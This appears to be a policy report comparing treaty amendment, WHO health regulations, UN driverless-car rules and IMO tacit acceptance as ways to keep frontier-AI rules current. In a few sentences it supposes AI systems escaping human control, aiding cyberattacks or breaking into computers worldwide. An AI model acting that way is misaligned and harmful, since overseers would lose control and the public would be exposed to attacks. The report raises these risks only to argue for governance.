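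A protocol has one advantage over an amendment, because its drafters can set their own conditions for entry into force. A protocol on frontier training could take effect after five ratifications, and reluctant parties to the convention could stay out of it. But a protocol is itself a treaty. A state that ratified the convention agreed to its general principles, not to a later limit on model size, so its government must seek approval at home again, from a parliament that may have changed since. The Kigali Amendment of 2016 to the ozone treaties, which limited a new group of gases, also needed new ratifications. The Pandemic Agreement, which the World Health Assembly adopted in 2025, needs sixty ratifications.

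Data protection, another field in which technology changed faster than a treaty, shows how the problem recurs. The Council of Europe opened its data protection convention for signature in 1981 and adopted a protocol to modernize it in 2018. The protocol required ratification by all parties, but after five years, 38 ratifications would be enough to bring it into force among the states that had ratified. It was still not in force when the five years ended in October 2023.

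Protocols also make participation more uneven. If a protocol on frontier AI were added, some states would be bound by both texts, some by the convention alone and some by neither. Each later protocol could divide states further.

Villalobos and Maas accept that framework conventions are often ineffective. For AI, they propose a hybrid convention with a wide scope that also sets firm obligations and means of enforcement from the start on issues where states already agree. This would give it more substance than a purely general text, but the firm obligations would be no easier to update unless the convention also let its conference of the parties change them.

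The Council of Europe's AI convention does not give its conference the power to adopt binding rules. The conference can discuss problems, propose amendments and recommend interpretations, but according to the explanatory report those recommendations are non-binding. The convention also has no technical annex that the conference could revise, unlike the Rotterdam Convention with its list of chemicals. The parties could create an annex and let the conference amend it by vote, but they would first need either an amendment accepted by all of them or a protocol, which would bind only the states that ratified it.

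## The World Health Assembly's binding health regulations

An amendment to the Council of Europe's convention needs every party's acceptance, but the Assembly of the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, can adopt regulations on some health matters that bind all members except those that refuse in time. In June 2024 it used this power to make the largest change in two decades to the world's rules on epidemics. Fifteen months later the new text bound about 180 states, none of which had needed to ratify it. Eleven governments, including that of the United States, had rejected it.

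### Articles 19, 21 and 22

WHO's founding treaty, its Constitution of 1946, gives the Assembly two ways to make law. Under Article 19, the Assembly can adopt a treaty on any matter within WHO's competence by a two-thirds vote, but members must then ratify it in the usual way. Article 20 adds mild pressure by requiring each member to take some action on acceptance within eighteen months, and to give its reasons if it has not accepted the treaty by then. The Assembly has adopted only two treaties under Article 19, the tobacco convention of 2003 and the Pandemic Agreement of 2025.

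Article 21 lets the Assembly adopt regulations, but only on five subjects:

- (a) quarantine requirements and other procedures to prevent the international spread of disease
- (b) the naming and classification of diseases, causes of death and public health practices
- (c) standards for diagnostic procedures for international use
- (d) standards for the safety, purity and potency of biological, pharmaceutical and similar products in international trade
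- (e) the advertising and labelling of those products

Under Article 22, a regulation comes into force for every member after WHO gives notice of it, except for members that reject it or enter a reservation within the period stated in the notice. A member enters a reservation to refuse part of the text. The Assembly can adopt a regulation by a simple majority, while a treaty needs two-thirds. Governments can tolerate being bound by default on the easier vote because each of them may refuse.

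The Assembly has made only two sets of regulations. The first, from 1948, deals with statistics on disease and death. The current version requires members that compile such statistics to use the latest revision of the International Classification of Diseases, WHO's standard list of diagnoses. When the Assembly revises the list, these members must use the new version and get no new chance to opt out. A rule on AI testing could similarly refer to a standard that an assembly keeps up to date, although governments would probably be more protective of their right to refuse if the standard limited their companies.

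The second set began in 1951 as a replacement for a series of older treaties on cholera, plague and other diseases, and later became the International Health Regulations. In the preamble, WHO (1951) gave easier revision as one reason for the change, since epidemics and scientific knowledge would keep changing. Phelan and Gostin (2025), in *The International Health Regulations (Fourth Edition)*, quote a 1952 WHO commentary that contrasted the new method with the "cumbrous procedure of special international conferences and ratifications". Both specialize in global health law, and Gostin sat on the committee that reviewed the recent amendments for WHO.

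For thirty years the method worked as its designers had hoped. The Assembly amended or replaced the regulations eight times between 1955 and 1981, but then left them unchanged for more than two decades. Members asked for a revision in 1995, because air travel had grown and the regulations covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever. They adopted one in 2005, after the SARS epidemic had shown how little the old text could do. The voting rules had not changed in the meantime, but governments did not make the revision a priority until the epidemic.

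The 2005 text dealt with obsolescence in another way, by dropping the list of diseases as the main trigger for reporting. A government must now notify WHO of any event that meets two of four general criteria, such as being unusual or likely to spread across borders. The regulations therefore covered the new coronavirus that appeared in 2019 without any amendment. An AI rule that required governments to report incidents meeting general criteria would stay current longer than one tied to a compute threshold, but it would leave more to the judgment of each government, which may prefer not to report.

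### Cutting the wait from 24 months to 12

Any party or WHO's Director-General can propose an amendment to the health regulations. The Director-General must send the text to all parties at least four months before the Assembly that will consider it. After the Assembly adopts an amendment, the Director-General formally notifies the parties. Until recently, a party had 18 months from that notification to reject the amendment or enter a reservation, and the amendment took effect 24 months after the notification.

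In January 2022 the United States proposed a broad package of changes to the regulations, including a shorter timetable for amendments. That May the Assembly could agree only on the timetable. It cut the period for refusing an amendment to 10 months and the wait for entry into force to 12 months. The Assembly adopted this change on 28 May 2022, but it did not take effect until 31 May 2024 because the old timetable still applied to it.

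| Change to the regulations | Adopted | In force | Wait | Parties that rejected it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete revision | May 2005 | June 2007 | 2 years 1 month | None |
| Yellow fever certificates valid for life | May 2014 | July 2016 | 2 years 2 months | None |
| Shorter timetable | May 2022 | May 2024 | 2 years | 4 |
| Pandemic reforms | June 2024 | September 2025 | 1 year 4 months | 11 |

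Direct adoption was not always faster than ratification. The tobacco convention took effect in February 2005, 21 months after its adoption in May 2003. The 2005 health regulations took 25 months, although no state had to ratify them. But they bound almost every WHO member when they took effect, while the tobacco convention started with about forty parties. A fixed waiting period is predictable and gives every government time to prepare, but it also delays those that are ready.

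An amendment now takes at least sixteen months or so to go from formal proposal to binding effect. If the computation needed for a given AI capability halved every year, as in the earlier illustration, a new compute threshold would be about two and a half times too high when it took effect, compared with about five times under the old timetable. Both figures assume the minimum time, and the pandemic reforms took longer. Governments had to submit their proposals by the end of September 2022, and the reforms took effect three years later, when a threshold would have been eight times too high.

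Negotiation took up much of the extra time. Governments made more than 300 proposals, and the Assembly adopted a much reduced package by consensus on 1 June 2024, the last day of its session. The Director-General did not notify the parties until 19 September, nearly sixteen weeks later. The regulations set no deadline for this notification, which had taken three days in 2022.

WHO's Director-General can issue temporary recommendations as soon as he declares an international health emergency, but they do not bind governments. The regulations have no fast track for binding changes.

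### Why eleven governments refused

The 2024 amendments created a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", and required each party to name a national authority to coordinate its work under the regulations. They also set up a committee of the parties to help with implementation and a mechanism to coordinate funding, and gave WHO duties to make access to vaccines and other health products fairer.

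For many governments, accepting the amendments took little effort. Dalton (2025) told the British parliament in *International Health Regulations amendments* that officials had reviewed the text during the ten months allowed and found that the United Kingdom already complied with all but three of the new obligations. It still had to name its health security agency as the national authority, add the new alert to its pandemic plans and send representatives to the committee.

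Eleven of the 196 parties rejected the amendments: Argentina, Austria, Brazil, Canada, the Czech Republic, Germany, Israel, Italy, the Netherlands, the Philippines and the United States. According to Burci's *Introductory note to Int'l Health Regulations (2005)* (2026), seven of them did so because their constitutions require parliament to approve new international obligations first. Germany wrote to WHO that it "greatly regrets" its rejection, and the Philippines welcomed the amendments in the same note that rejected them. All seven expect to withdraw their rejections once parliament agrees, and the amendments will then bind them from the day WHO receives the withdrawal. In Germany, the lower house passed the necessary act, but the Bundesrat, which represents the states, also had to consent (German Federal Ministry of Health, *Bundestag adopts amendment of the International Health Regulations*).

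For these seven countries, direct adoption works much like ratification, because they reject the rule to avoid being bound before parliament has voted. Burci questions whether it was wise to shorten the timetable, and Canada's experience supports the doubt. The Government of Canada's *Amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) records that Canada formally accepted the 2022 change on 24 May 2024, one week before it took effect. Canada had taken almost two years to approve a shorter deadline, and that deadline then left it too little time to approve the next set of amendments.

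A longer period would not have helped every government. The Netherlands had rejected the 2022 change, so it still had 18 months to decide on the 2024 amendments. In February 2025, with 13 months left, it told WHO that its parliament could not finish in time. A shorter period for refusing AI rules would let them take effect sooner, but more governments would refuse merely because their parliaments are slow. A parliament would probably also want longer to study a limit on its technology companies than a change to vaccination certificates.

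The other four refusals, by Argentina, Israel, Italy and the United States, appear to be political, and Burci sees no clear prospect of their ending. The United States reversed its position. *The United States Endorses Amendments to the International Health Regulations* (2024), a note in the American Journal of International Law, reports that the country and forty other members had proposed revisions more than two years before the Biden administration endorsed the result. The Trump administration rejected the amendments in July 2025. Health Secretary Robert Kennedy Jr. and Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that they could interfere with the country's sovereign right to make health policy. According to Observador's *Estados Unidos rejeitam alterações adotadas pela OMS para combater pandemias* (2025), they also argued that the amendments did too little to protect WHO from political influence,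 especially from China.

Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, WHO's Director-General, replied that the amendments respect sovereignty and that WHO cannot order lockdowns. He was right about the text, but the objection was not only about what the amendments say. The government that objected has also opposed UN governance of AI on similar grounds, even where the UN body could only give advice.

The United States had to reject the amendments because leaving WHO would not have been enough to avoid them. President Trump had given notice of withdrawal in January 2025, effective a year later, but the State Department still expected the amendments to bind the country unless it rejected them. Phelan and Gostin explain that a state's duties under the regulations do not obviously end with its WHO membership. The regulations let only parties that were never WHO members, such as the Holy See and Liechtenstein,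 withdraw from them, on six months' notice. Phelan and Gostin think the United States would most resemble those parties and would remain bound by the last version of the regulations it had accepted.

### Three versions in force at once

The South Centre (2025), an intergovernmental research organization of developing countries, describes the regulations as binding on all members, subject to reservations and rejections. Successive refusals have left parties with different texts. The table shows the position in November 2025.

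| Version of the regulations | Parties |
|---|---|
| The 2005 text with the 2014, 2022 and 2024 amendments | About 180 |
| The 2005 text with the 2014 and 2022 amendments | Argentina, Austria, Brazil, Canada, Czech Republic, Germany, Israel, Italy, Philippines, United States |
| The 2005 text with the 2014 amendment only | Iran, Netherlands, New Zealand, Slovakia |

The third group exists because those four states rejected the 2022 change and kept the old timetable. The circular letter in which WHO (2024) notified parties of the latest amendments therefore gave most of them until 19 July 2025 to respond, but gave the four until 19 March 2026. For any of the four that did not refuse by then, the amendments were to take effect on 19 September 2026, a year later than for everyone else. A future amendment would also have two timetables.

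A party can accept an amendment with a reservation, but the Assembly can reject the reservation. Switzerland accepted the 2024 amendments except for the duty to manage misinformation, citing freedom of expression. Other parties have three months to object to a reservation to an amendment. If a third of them object and the state keeps its reservation, the Assembly can decide by majority that the reservation defeats the purpose of the regulations. The amendment then does not bind that state until it drops the reservation. Croatia and Cyprus asked for more time instead, and the regulations allow a party up to a year after entry into force to adjust its laws.

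Having states bound by different versions of the regulations is awkward but workable for disease control. All parties still share the 2005 duties to watch for outbreaks and report them. If the Director-General declared a pandemic emergency, the new alert level would have no legal standing for the eleven states that rejected it, and it is unclear whether they could sit on the new committee. Most of the world would still be working from the same text.

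With frontier AI, a similar list of refusals would matter far more. China spoke in favour of the 2024 amendments and did not reject them, so an AI rule with the same outcome would bind China but not the United States. The Chinese government could foresee this and refuse as well. Late refusals make this problem worse. WHO received the American rejection on 17 July 2025, two days before the deadline, and Italy's on 18 July. A refusal after the deadline has no effect, so a government that had stayed silent because it expected its rival to accept would have had almost no time to refuse too, and the regulations offer members no way to leave later. An Assembly could avoid this problem by making an AI rule take effect only if certain named states had not opted out. That would reassure each of them, but it would also let any one of them stop the rule for all, as each of the 44 named states can with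 the nuclear test ban.

States that accept regulations do not always comply with them. No WHO member rejected the 2005 regulations, under which countries that reported an outbreak were to be spared unnecessary travel and trade restrictions. Phelan and Gostin write that governments "almost entirely obliterated" this norm during COVID-19. The regulations had no means of enforcement, and the new committee may only assist governments. The lack of specific consent can hardly explain the violations, because every state had 18 months to refuse.

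### The same Assembly's treaty

The Pandemic Agreement is an unusually close comparison, since WHO members negotiated it alongside the 2024 amendments and for the same reason. For some time they left open whether it would be a treaty under Article 19 or regulations under Article 21, and they eventually chose a treaty. The Assembly adopted the agreement in May 2025, after more than three years of talks.

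No state can yet sign or ratify the Pandemic Agreement. To reach a deal, governments left to a later annex the details of a system under which countries would share samples and genetic data from dangerous pathogens and receive a share of the resulting vaccines, tests and treatments. The Assembly was supposed to approve the annex in May 2026. According to The Straits Times' *WHO states strike deal to extend talks on pandemic treaty* (2026), African countries in particular wanted assurances of access to products made from their data, while European countries with large pharmaceutical industries warned that compulsory sharing could hold back research. The Assembly extended the talks by up to a year. In November 2026, WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) confirmed that the target was still May 2027.

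The treaty will then need sixty ratifications. Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand who co-chaired an independent review of the COVID-19 response, said in May 2026 that it could be two to three years from taking effect. The amended regulations, by contrast, already bound most of the world by September 2025.

This comparison makes the regulations look somewhat better than they are, because governments put the hardest questions into the treaty. A regulation on pathogen sharing would have met the same disagreement before adoption. A majority could have outvoted the countries with large drug companies, but those countries could then have rejected the regulation, and it would have been of little use without them. Article 21 would have removed only the wait for sixty ratifications after adoption. Much the same is true of an AI rule. A quicker final stage will not help if the United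 States and China disagree on the substance, but if they agree, it could bring in most other countries about a year after notification.

### How far Article 21 could reach into AI

The Assembly has never regulated AI under Article 21, so the reach of the power has to be inferred. Members have tended to read it broadly. Phelan and Gostin report that a committee preparing the WHO Constitution wanted the power to cover every subject the Assembly might act on. They see the 2024 provisions on funding and access to health products as confirming a broad reading, because members adopted them as measures against the spread of disease.

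On that reading, the Assembly could regulate medical AI. Since 2021, WHO has recommended software that checks chest X-rays for signs of tuberculosis as an alternative to human readers for screening people aged 15 and over. The Assembly could arguably turn such advice into a regulation under subject (c), diagnostic standards. The regulation might require members to allow the software only after it has been tested on patients like those it will serve, and to make developers report significant updates to the model.

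Subject (d), which covers the safety of medical products, is less promising because "purity and potency" are properties of substances, and "similar products" more naturally means vaccines or blood products than software. A drug designed with AI would fall under (d) like any other drug, but the regulation would govern the drug and not the AI system.

The subject in Article 21 closest to frontier AI is probably (a), the international spread of disease. The 2005 regulations cover disease of any origin, and when the United States accepted them, it recorded its understanding that governments must report potential emergencies caused by the accidental or deliberate release of biological material. Some members might therefore argue that the Assembly could require governments to test whether AI models can help someone make a dangerous pathogen. This would stretch the text a long way, because a rule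 on releasing software deals with disease less directly than quarantine, surveillance or even outbreak prevention does. A majority might still adopt such a rule, but governments that thought it exceeded WHO's powers would have an easy reason to reject it.

Even this reading would not cover general-purpose models as such. A compute threshold applies to a model whatever people later use it for, and most of the dangers it is meant to address, including cyberattacks and loss of human control, are not diseases. If a company sold a general-purpose model as a diagnostic tool, a regulation could set conditions for that use, but the company could still train the model and release it for other uses.

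The International Court of Justice drew a similar line in 1996, when it refused by eleven votes to three to answer WHO's question about whether using nuclear weapons was legal. It did advise the General Assembly on nuclear weapons the same day. The Court accepted that WHO may deal with the health effects of nuclear weapons, but held that the legality of using them was outside WHO's field. By the same reasoning, WHO could deal with the effects of AI on patients but not decide whether a company may train a given model.

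WHO's members could add AI to the list in Article 21 by amending the Constitution. That would take a two-thirds vote of the Assembly and acceptance by two-thirds of the members, after which the amendment would bind every member. In 1998 the Assembly voted to enlarge WHO's executive board from 32 seats to 34, and it took until 2005 for enough members to accept.

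## The UN vehicle forum's rules for driverless cars

WHO's regulations could cover AI only through its effects on health. Governments have come closer to directly adopting an AI rule in road transport. On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body in Geneva where governments write technical standards for vehicles, approved rules for automated driving systems. These systems consist of sensors and software that can do all of the driving, and they depend heavily on AI.

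The Forum approved the rules in two legal forms because its members work under two treaties. UN Regulation No. 185, made under a 1958 agreement, will bind every party that does not decline it, unless too many parties object. Global Technical Regulation No. 26, made under a 1998 agreement, has legal force in a country only after its government writes it into national law. The United States and China belong only to the 1998 agreement.

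### From the June vote to a binding regulation

All parties to the 1958 Agreement sit on its Administrative Committee, which is therefore an Assembly. The committee can approve a new regulation by four-fifths of the votes cast if at least half of the parties are present. Under the current text (United Nations, 2016), the UN Secretary-General then notifies every party, and the regulation counts as adopted unless more than one-fifth of them object within six months. This procedure, called tacit acceptance, also governs many technical rules in shipping.

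Regulation No. 185 will enter into force at the end of January 2027 at the earliest. The United Nations (2026) sent the parties formal notice of the draft on 30 July, about a month after the vote, and the six-month period runs from that notice. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported in June that the rules would enter into force in roughly one month, which was wrong for this regulation.

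According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a page of session records on a site that tracks vehicle rule-making, the Forum's technical group on automated vehicles had agreed on both drafts in January 2026.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| November 2023 | The technical group proposes drafting both rules together by 2026 |
| January 2026 | The group agrees the drafts and sends them to the Forum |
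| 24 June 2026 | The Forum approves the rules |
| 28 July 2026 | The Administrative Committee sends Regulation No. 185 to the Secretary-General |
| 30 July 2026 | The Secretary-General notifies the parties, and the six months begin |
| 30 January 2027 | The period for objections ends |

Work on the global regulation began before the period the table covers. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Sidley, describes roughly ten years of work.

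The Dutch Treaty Database's *Agreement concerning the Adoption of Harmonized Technical United Nations Regulations* lists 62 parties, so thirteen objections would stop Regulation No. 185 for everyone. The EU could block it alone, because it casts the votes of its 27 member states. In the committee's 2026 vote on a change to another regulation, GlobalAutoRegs recorded 35 parties present, all in favour. If that count included the EU's 27 votes, as the agreement's rules imply, only eight other parties took part. A proposal needs 28 votes at a meeting of that size, so the EU could defeat any proposal alone and would need only one more vote to pass one it supported.

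An EU objection to Regulation No. 185 is very unlikely. Before each meeting of the Forum, the EU's governments agree on a common position, based on a proposal from the Commission. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2026), dated 1 June, three weeks before the vote, recommended supporting the driverless car rules. Vehicle standards are an exclusive EU power, and no national parliament has to approve the result. Slow parliamentary approval, which led Austria, the Czech Republic, Germany and the Netherlands to reject WHO's 2024 amendments, is therefore not an obstacle.

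The parties have made it harder over time to outvote a minority. Under a text circulated by the United Nations (1994), more than one-third of the parties had to object to stop a regulation. The revision in force since September 2017 lowered that share to one-fifth. It also raised the majority required in the committee from two-thirds to four-fifths, according to the European Parliament's *United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) 'Revised 1958 Agreement'*. The revision was partly meant to attract more parties, and newcomers are probably more willing to join if existing members cannot easily impose rules on them.

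### What the regulation binds a party to do

A party can refuse Regulation No. 185 during the six months, or agree to it but give notice that it will not apply it yet. A party that stays out can join later on sixty days' notice, and one that has joined can leave on a year's notice. WHO's health regulations do not allow members to leave in this way. When Australia, Cambodia, Thailand and Vietnam joined the agreement, each declared that it would not apply any of the regulations for the time being. Any one regulation will therefore cover fewer countries than the list of 62 parties suggests.

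Even a party that applies the regulation takes on a limited duty, mainly to accept vehicles that another party has approved under it, without testing them again. It may keep its own national rules and let manufacturers choose which set to follow. Regulation No. 185 will not stop a government from allowing a less safe driverless car at home, provided it also accepts those that meet the UN standard. The regulation also does not give driverless vehicles permission to use public roads. National authorities still have to grant that permission, according to electrive's *UNECE adopts regulatory framework for fully autonomous vehicles* (2026).

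This works because each party gains when the others accept its approvals. A manufacturer with one approval can sell in many countries, and a government that stays out loses that benefit for its own industry. The EU goes further than the agreement requires by building many UN regulations into its own vehicle approval law, sometimes as compulsory requirements and sometimes as an alternative to EU rules.

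Under the agreement, if a party finds that approved vehicles do not meet a regulation's technical requirements, the country that approved them must fix the problem, normally within three months, or withdraw the approval. In the meantime, other parties may ban sales of the vehicles on their territory. Neither the health regulations nor the Council of Europe's AI treaty gives governments such a direct remedy.

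### The version open to the United States and China

The 1958 Agreement is based on the assumption that most governments approve a vehicle model before it goes on sale. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles and the government checks afterwards, which is one reason the country never joined. China, Canada and India have not joined either. In 1998 governments created a parallel agreement with looser duties.

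The United Nations' *Agreement concerning the Establishing of Global Technical Regulations for Wheeled Vehicles* (1998) was designed to include the largest markets from the start. Five parties could bring it into force if they included the European Community, Japan and the United States. If that had not happened within fifteen months, eight parties would have been enough, as long as one of those three was among them. An AI agreement could use the same kind of rule. A similar fallback would have spared the nuclear test ban treaty its thirty-year wait to take effect, although a test ban without some nuclear powers is worth much less than a car standard without some car markets.

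Parties to the 1998 Agreement adopt global regulations by consensus, so one objection from a party present and voting blocks adoption. The objector must explain its objection in writing within 60 days, or its vote counts as a vote in favour. An adopted regulation is complete on the day of the vote, but it does not yet oblige anyone to apply it. A party that voted for it must submit it to its national rulemaking process and "seek to make a final decision expeditiously". If the party decides against it, it must notify the Secretary-General and give its reasons. If it has not decided after a year, it must report on its progress then and every year until it does.

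| | 1958 Agreement | 1998 Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Rule on driverless cars | UN Regulation No. 185 | Global Technical Regulation No. 26 |
| Vote needed | Four-fifths of the votes cast | Consensus |
| What follows | Binds after six months unless more than one-fifth of parties object | Each party that voted for it considers it for national law |
| How a state stays out | It gives notice | It decides not to adopt the rule and gives its reasons |
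| Large car markets | EU, Japan, South Korea, United Kingdom | The same four, and also Canada, China, India, United States |

Like Article 20 of WHO's Constitution, the duty to explain a refusal puts some pressure on governments but leaves the decision to them.

China and the United States have used this freedom differently. In January 2026 China's representative told the technical group that China was preparing a more detailed national regulation based on the global draft. The American representative said the United States was proud of the work and would publish the draft for public comment. By October, according to GlobalAutoRegs, the US road safety agency was updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving, and its consultation runs until at least 31 July 2027. If the United States voted for the regulation and has not decided by then, its first progress report will be due in late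 August 2027.

American support for the rule is still notable because, four months before the June vote, the United States had voted against appointing the UN's scientific panel on AI. Internet Info Agency's *UN Adopts First Global Technical Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) names the United States as a joint leader of the project, with China, the EU, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan. The different positions probably have little to do with AI. Common car rules lower costs for American manufacturers, specialists from the road safety agency do much of the negotiating, and the United States can veto a global regulation or decline to adopt it.

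### What manufacturers must show

Most vehicle regulations set a test and a passing result, such as the force that a seat must withstand. The driverless car rules rely much less on such tests. A Japanese official who helped lead the drafting told the Forum in March that the rules depend more on how the manufacturer manages safety, its argument that the vehicle is safe, and monitoring after sale.

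The manufacturer must first have a safety management system, a set of procedures for finding and controlling risks throughout the driving system's life, from design to retirement. Auditors check that the procedures exist and work. The manufacturer then presents a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle does not pose an unreasonable risk, backed by evidence from simulation, test tracks and real roads. Manufacturers that rely on simulation must also show that their simulators are credible.

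After a vehicle is sold, its manufacturer must monitor how the automated driving system performs and report serious events to the authorities. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* describes this reporting as a feedback loop for regulators. Each vehicle must also carry a device that records safety-relevant data while the system is driving, so investigators can establish what happened in a crash.

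The rules require driverless cars to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, but leave open how to measure that standard. According to the draft guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a manufacturer should explain how it arrived at its own version of the standard, and authorities should not presume that any one approach is better. This flexibility lets the rules cover very different designs, but it also makes approval depend heavily on the judgment of the authority that reads the safety case. Every other party applying Regulation No. 185 must then accept the approval, so a manufacturer with a weak case would have a reason to apply where authorities are least demanding. Guidance that the Forum's technical group produced in November 2026 may narrow the differences between authorities by explaining to them in detail what evidence to expect.

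*First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, a statement from the international motoring federation FIA, treats the rules as the start of a framework that will keep changing, not as proof that the technology is ready.

### How amendments work

The 1958 Agreement handles amendments in nearly the same way as new regulations. The committee approves them by a four-fifths vote, and they take effect unless more than one-fifth object within six months. But only the parties already applying the regulation can vote and object, and an amendment that takes effect binds all of them. Unlike WHO members, a party cannot reject one amendment and keep the older text. A party that will not accept the change must give a year's notice and leave the whole regulation. During that year, it need only accept approvals under the version that applied when it gave notice.

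This rule largely prevents the splitting that has left three versions of the health regulations in force. It should make a reluctant government think harder before refusing a change, because refusing would mean losing the benefits of the whole regulation. But it could also lead such a government to leave the regulation over a single change.

The parties number their amendments as series or supplements. A new series, labelled 01, 02 and so on, changes what a vehicle must do to be approved, while a supplement makes a smaller change within the current series. The European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2026), for example, lists "Supplement 3 to the 07 series of amendments" to the regulation on electromagnetic interference. A new series can include transitional dates, such as the date until which parties must go on accepting approvals under the previous one. These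 dates give manufacturers time, often a year or more, to redesign their vehicles, so approvals under the older requirements can still be accepted long after an amendment enters into force.

A party to the agreement can also ask the committee to let it approve a new technology that is incompatible with an existing regulation, without waiting for an amendment. Granting this exemption again takes four-fifths of the votes.

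The Forum meets three times a year and can move quickly. Regulation No. 171, on systems that assist a human driver, entered into force in September 2024. GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026) records that the committee approved the regulation's 02 series of amendments 21 months later. At the same meeting, the committee passed 92 amendments to adapt 88 existing regulations to driverless vehicles, including those without a steering wheel or pedals.

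Regulation No. 185 will have taken about twelve months to enter into force after the technical group agreed on it. In the earlier illustration, a compute threshold adopted on the same schedule would be twice as high as it should be when it took effect, compared with two and a half times as high under WHO's shortest timetable. A phase-in period would remove this advantage over WHO's process.

Much of this speed, though, comes from amendments that manufacturers want. The 2026 changes to Regulation No. 171 deal with cars that start highway manoeuvres without asking the driver to hold the wheel, and the 92 amendments remove obstacles to selling vehicles with no driver controls. The carmakers' international association told the Forum that the industry was satisfied with the driverless car rules. Frontier AI developers would have less reason to welcome a lower compute threshold, and the procedure's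 record on vehicles gives little idea of how fast it would be if companies lobbied hard against a change.

Work on the next version of the driverless car rules has started, under a plan that runs to 2028. Japan wants the group to consider "end-to-end" systems, in which one AI model handles everything from interpreting camera images to choosing a manoeuvre. Such models adapt well to unfamiliar traffic and need less detailed maps, but investigators may be unable to work out why one caused a crash. The European Commission has suggested requiring manufacturers to have an emergency plan for failures that affect a whole fleet at once.

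Under the 1998 Agreement, governments must pass amendments by consensus, following the same procedure as for a new regulation. This applies even to minor corrections. The first proposal to amend Global Technical Regulation No. 26, due for discussion in January 2027, would correct paragraph references and change spellings such as "organisation" to "organization", according to GlobalAutoRegs.

### What carries over to general-purpose AI

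The method of the driverless car rules would suit general-purpose AI better than their legal mechanism. Like the general reporting criteria in the health regulations, a duty to manage risks and make a case for safety would remain useful longer than any compute threshold. In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed going further, with an AI management system for vehicle makers. Authorities would check how a company handles its data, tests its models and controls changes to them, without having to test each AI product separately or reapprove each model update. With few changes, such a rule could apply to developers of general-purpose models.

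The Forum is also debating whether to approve a driving system separately from the car, so that its supplier could sell it to several carmakers after a single assessment. The United Kingdom, which raised the possibility, warned in its paper that the requirements might be hard to divide, that a supplier might withhold information from the carmaker, and that legal responsibility could become unclear. The same difficulties arise when one company develops a general-purpose AI model and thousands of others build products on it.

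Type approval transfers less easily to AI. An authority checks a vehicle model, and the manufacturer then certifies that each vehicle it builds matches the approved one. Copies of an AI model match exactly, so conformity ought to be easier to guarantee than for cars, but an authority would have difficulty defining the use it is approving. A driverless car has one task, and its manufacturer states the conditions in which the car can perform it, such as highways in dry weather. People use a general-purpose model for tasks its developer never considered, and other companies modify it after release. There is also no equivalent of the careful human driver to serve as a standard for a system that might help with a cyberattack or escape human control.

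Governments can also stop a car at the border or keep it off the road, whereas a developer can offer an AI model over the internet from another country. Approval before sale would also come too late for an incident like the Hugging Face attack, which began in testing. The safety management duties could cover testing, but only in countries whose governments applied the rule to their own developers.

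For the same reason, the absence of the United States and China matters less for cars. An unsafe driverless car causes crashes where it drives, and Chinese and American manufacturers have to meet European rules to sell in Europe. The EU can therefore protect its own roads without binding either country. It could not protect itself this way from a frontier model that another country allowed to break into computers worldwide.

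The Forum also relies on governments that have approved vehicle parts under the 1958 Agreement for more than sixty years and have the laboratories, inspectors and test methods to do it. They approached driverless cars in stages, starting with *UN Regulation No 157* (2021), on systems that keep a car in its lane. Nothing comparable exists for frontier AI. A few governments have institutes that test models, but none of these issues an approval that other countries have agreed to accept.

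The Forum also could not simply add AI to its work. The 1958 Agreement covers wheeled vehicles and their parts, so it applies to an AI model only when the model is part of a vehicle. The agreement's text can be amended only if nobody objects for nine months. The 1998 Agreement is limited to the same subject, and a single objection also blocks changes to its text.

A separate agreement modeled on the 1958 Agreement would have to benefit the governments that joined. Vehicle makers want shared approvals because most of their large markets require proof that a car meets local rules before it can be sold. Most governments do not require approval before a company releases a general-purpose AI model. The EU's AI Act imposes duties on developers, but they do not need permission to release a model. Until large markets require approval, governments will have few approvals to recognize from one another,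 and a country that refused the rule would lose almost nothing.

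## Shipping rules and the code for autonomous ships

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, makes binding rules on safety and pollution through two committees on which every member state has a seat. Most of these rules take effect by tacit acceptance. Both the United States and China take part in this system, although they have stayed out of the vehicle forum's 1958 Agreement. In May 2026 the Maritime Safety Committee adopted a code for ships controlled by software or a remote operator, but kept it voluntary for several years. The Marine Environment Protection Committee has been trying since October 2025 to adopt a charge on ships' greenhouse gas emissions, and American opposition has been the main obstacle.

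### Why IMO stopped waiting for acceptances

The main treaty on ship safety is the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea, known as SOLAS. Governments wrote the first version in 1914, after the Titanic sank, and the fourth in 1960. According to *International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea*, a history from the UN's weather agency, WMO, they meant to keep the 1960 text current by amending it periodically. But under that text (reproduced in the legal database i-law), an amendment could not take effect until twelve months after two-thirds of the parties had accepted it.

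The 1960 convention needed fifteen acceptances to take effect, including seven from countries with large fleets. Amendments needed acceptance by two-thirds of the parties, which became a much larger number as more countries joined. IMO attributes the long delays to this, since amending a convention normally took more acceptances than bringing it into force.

IMO's members adopted several sets of amendments to the 1960 convention between 1966 and 1973, but none gathered enough acceptances to enter into force. The first set followed a 1965 fire on the cruise ship Yarmouth Castle that killed about 90 people. The United States imposed stricter fire standards on passenger ships using its ports without waiting for other governments.

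In 1974 governments replaced the convention with a new one that included all the amendments agreed by then. It also introduced tacit acceptance for amendments to the technical rules, as UN Atlas of the Oceans' *SOLAS Convention* explains. The new convention still needed ratification by at least 25 states with half of the world's merchant tonnage, and it did not enter into force until May 1980. Governments would face a similar initial wait if they needed a new treaty to create a tacit acceptance procedure for AI.

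### Two ways to block an amendment

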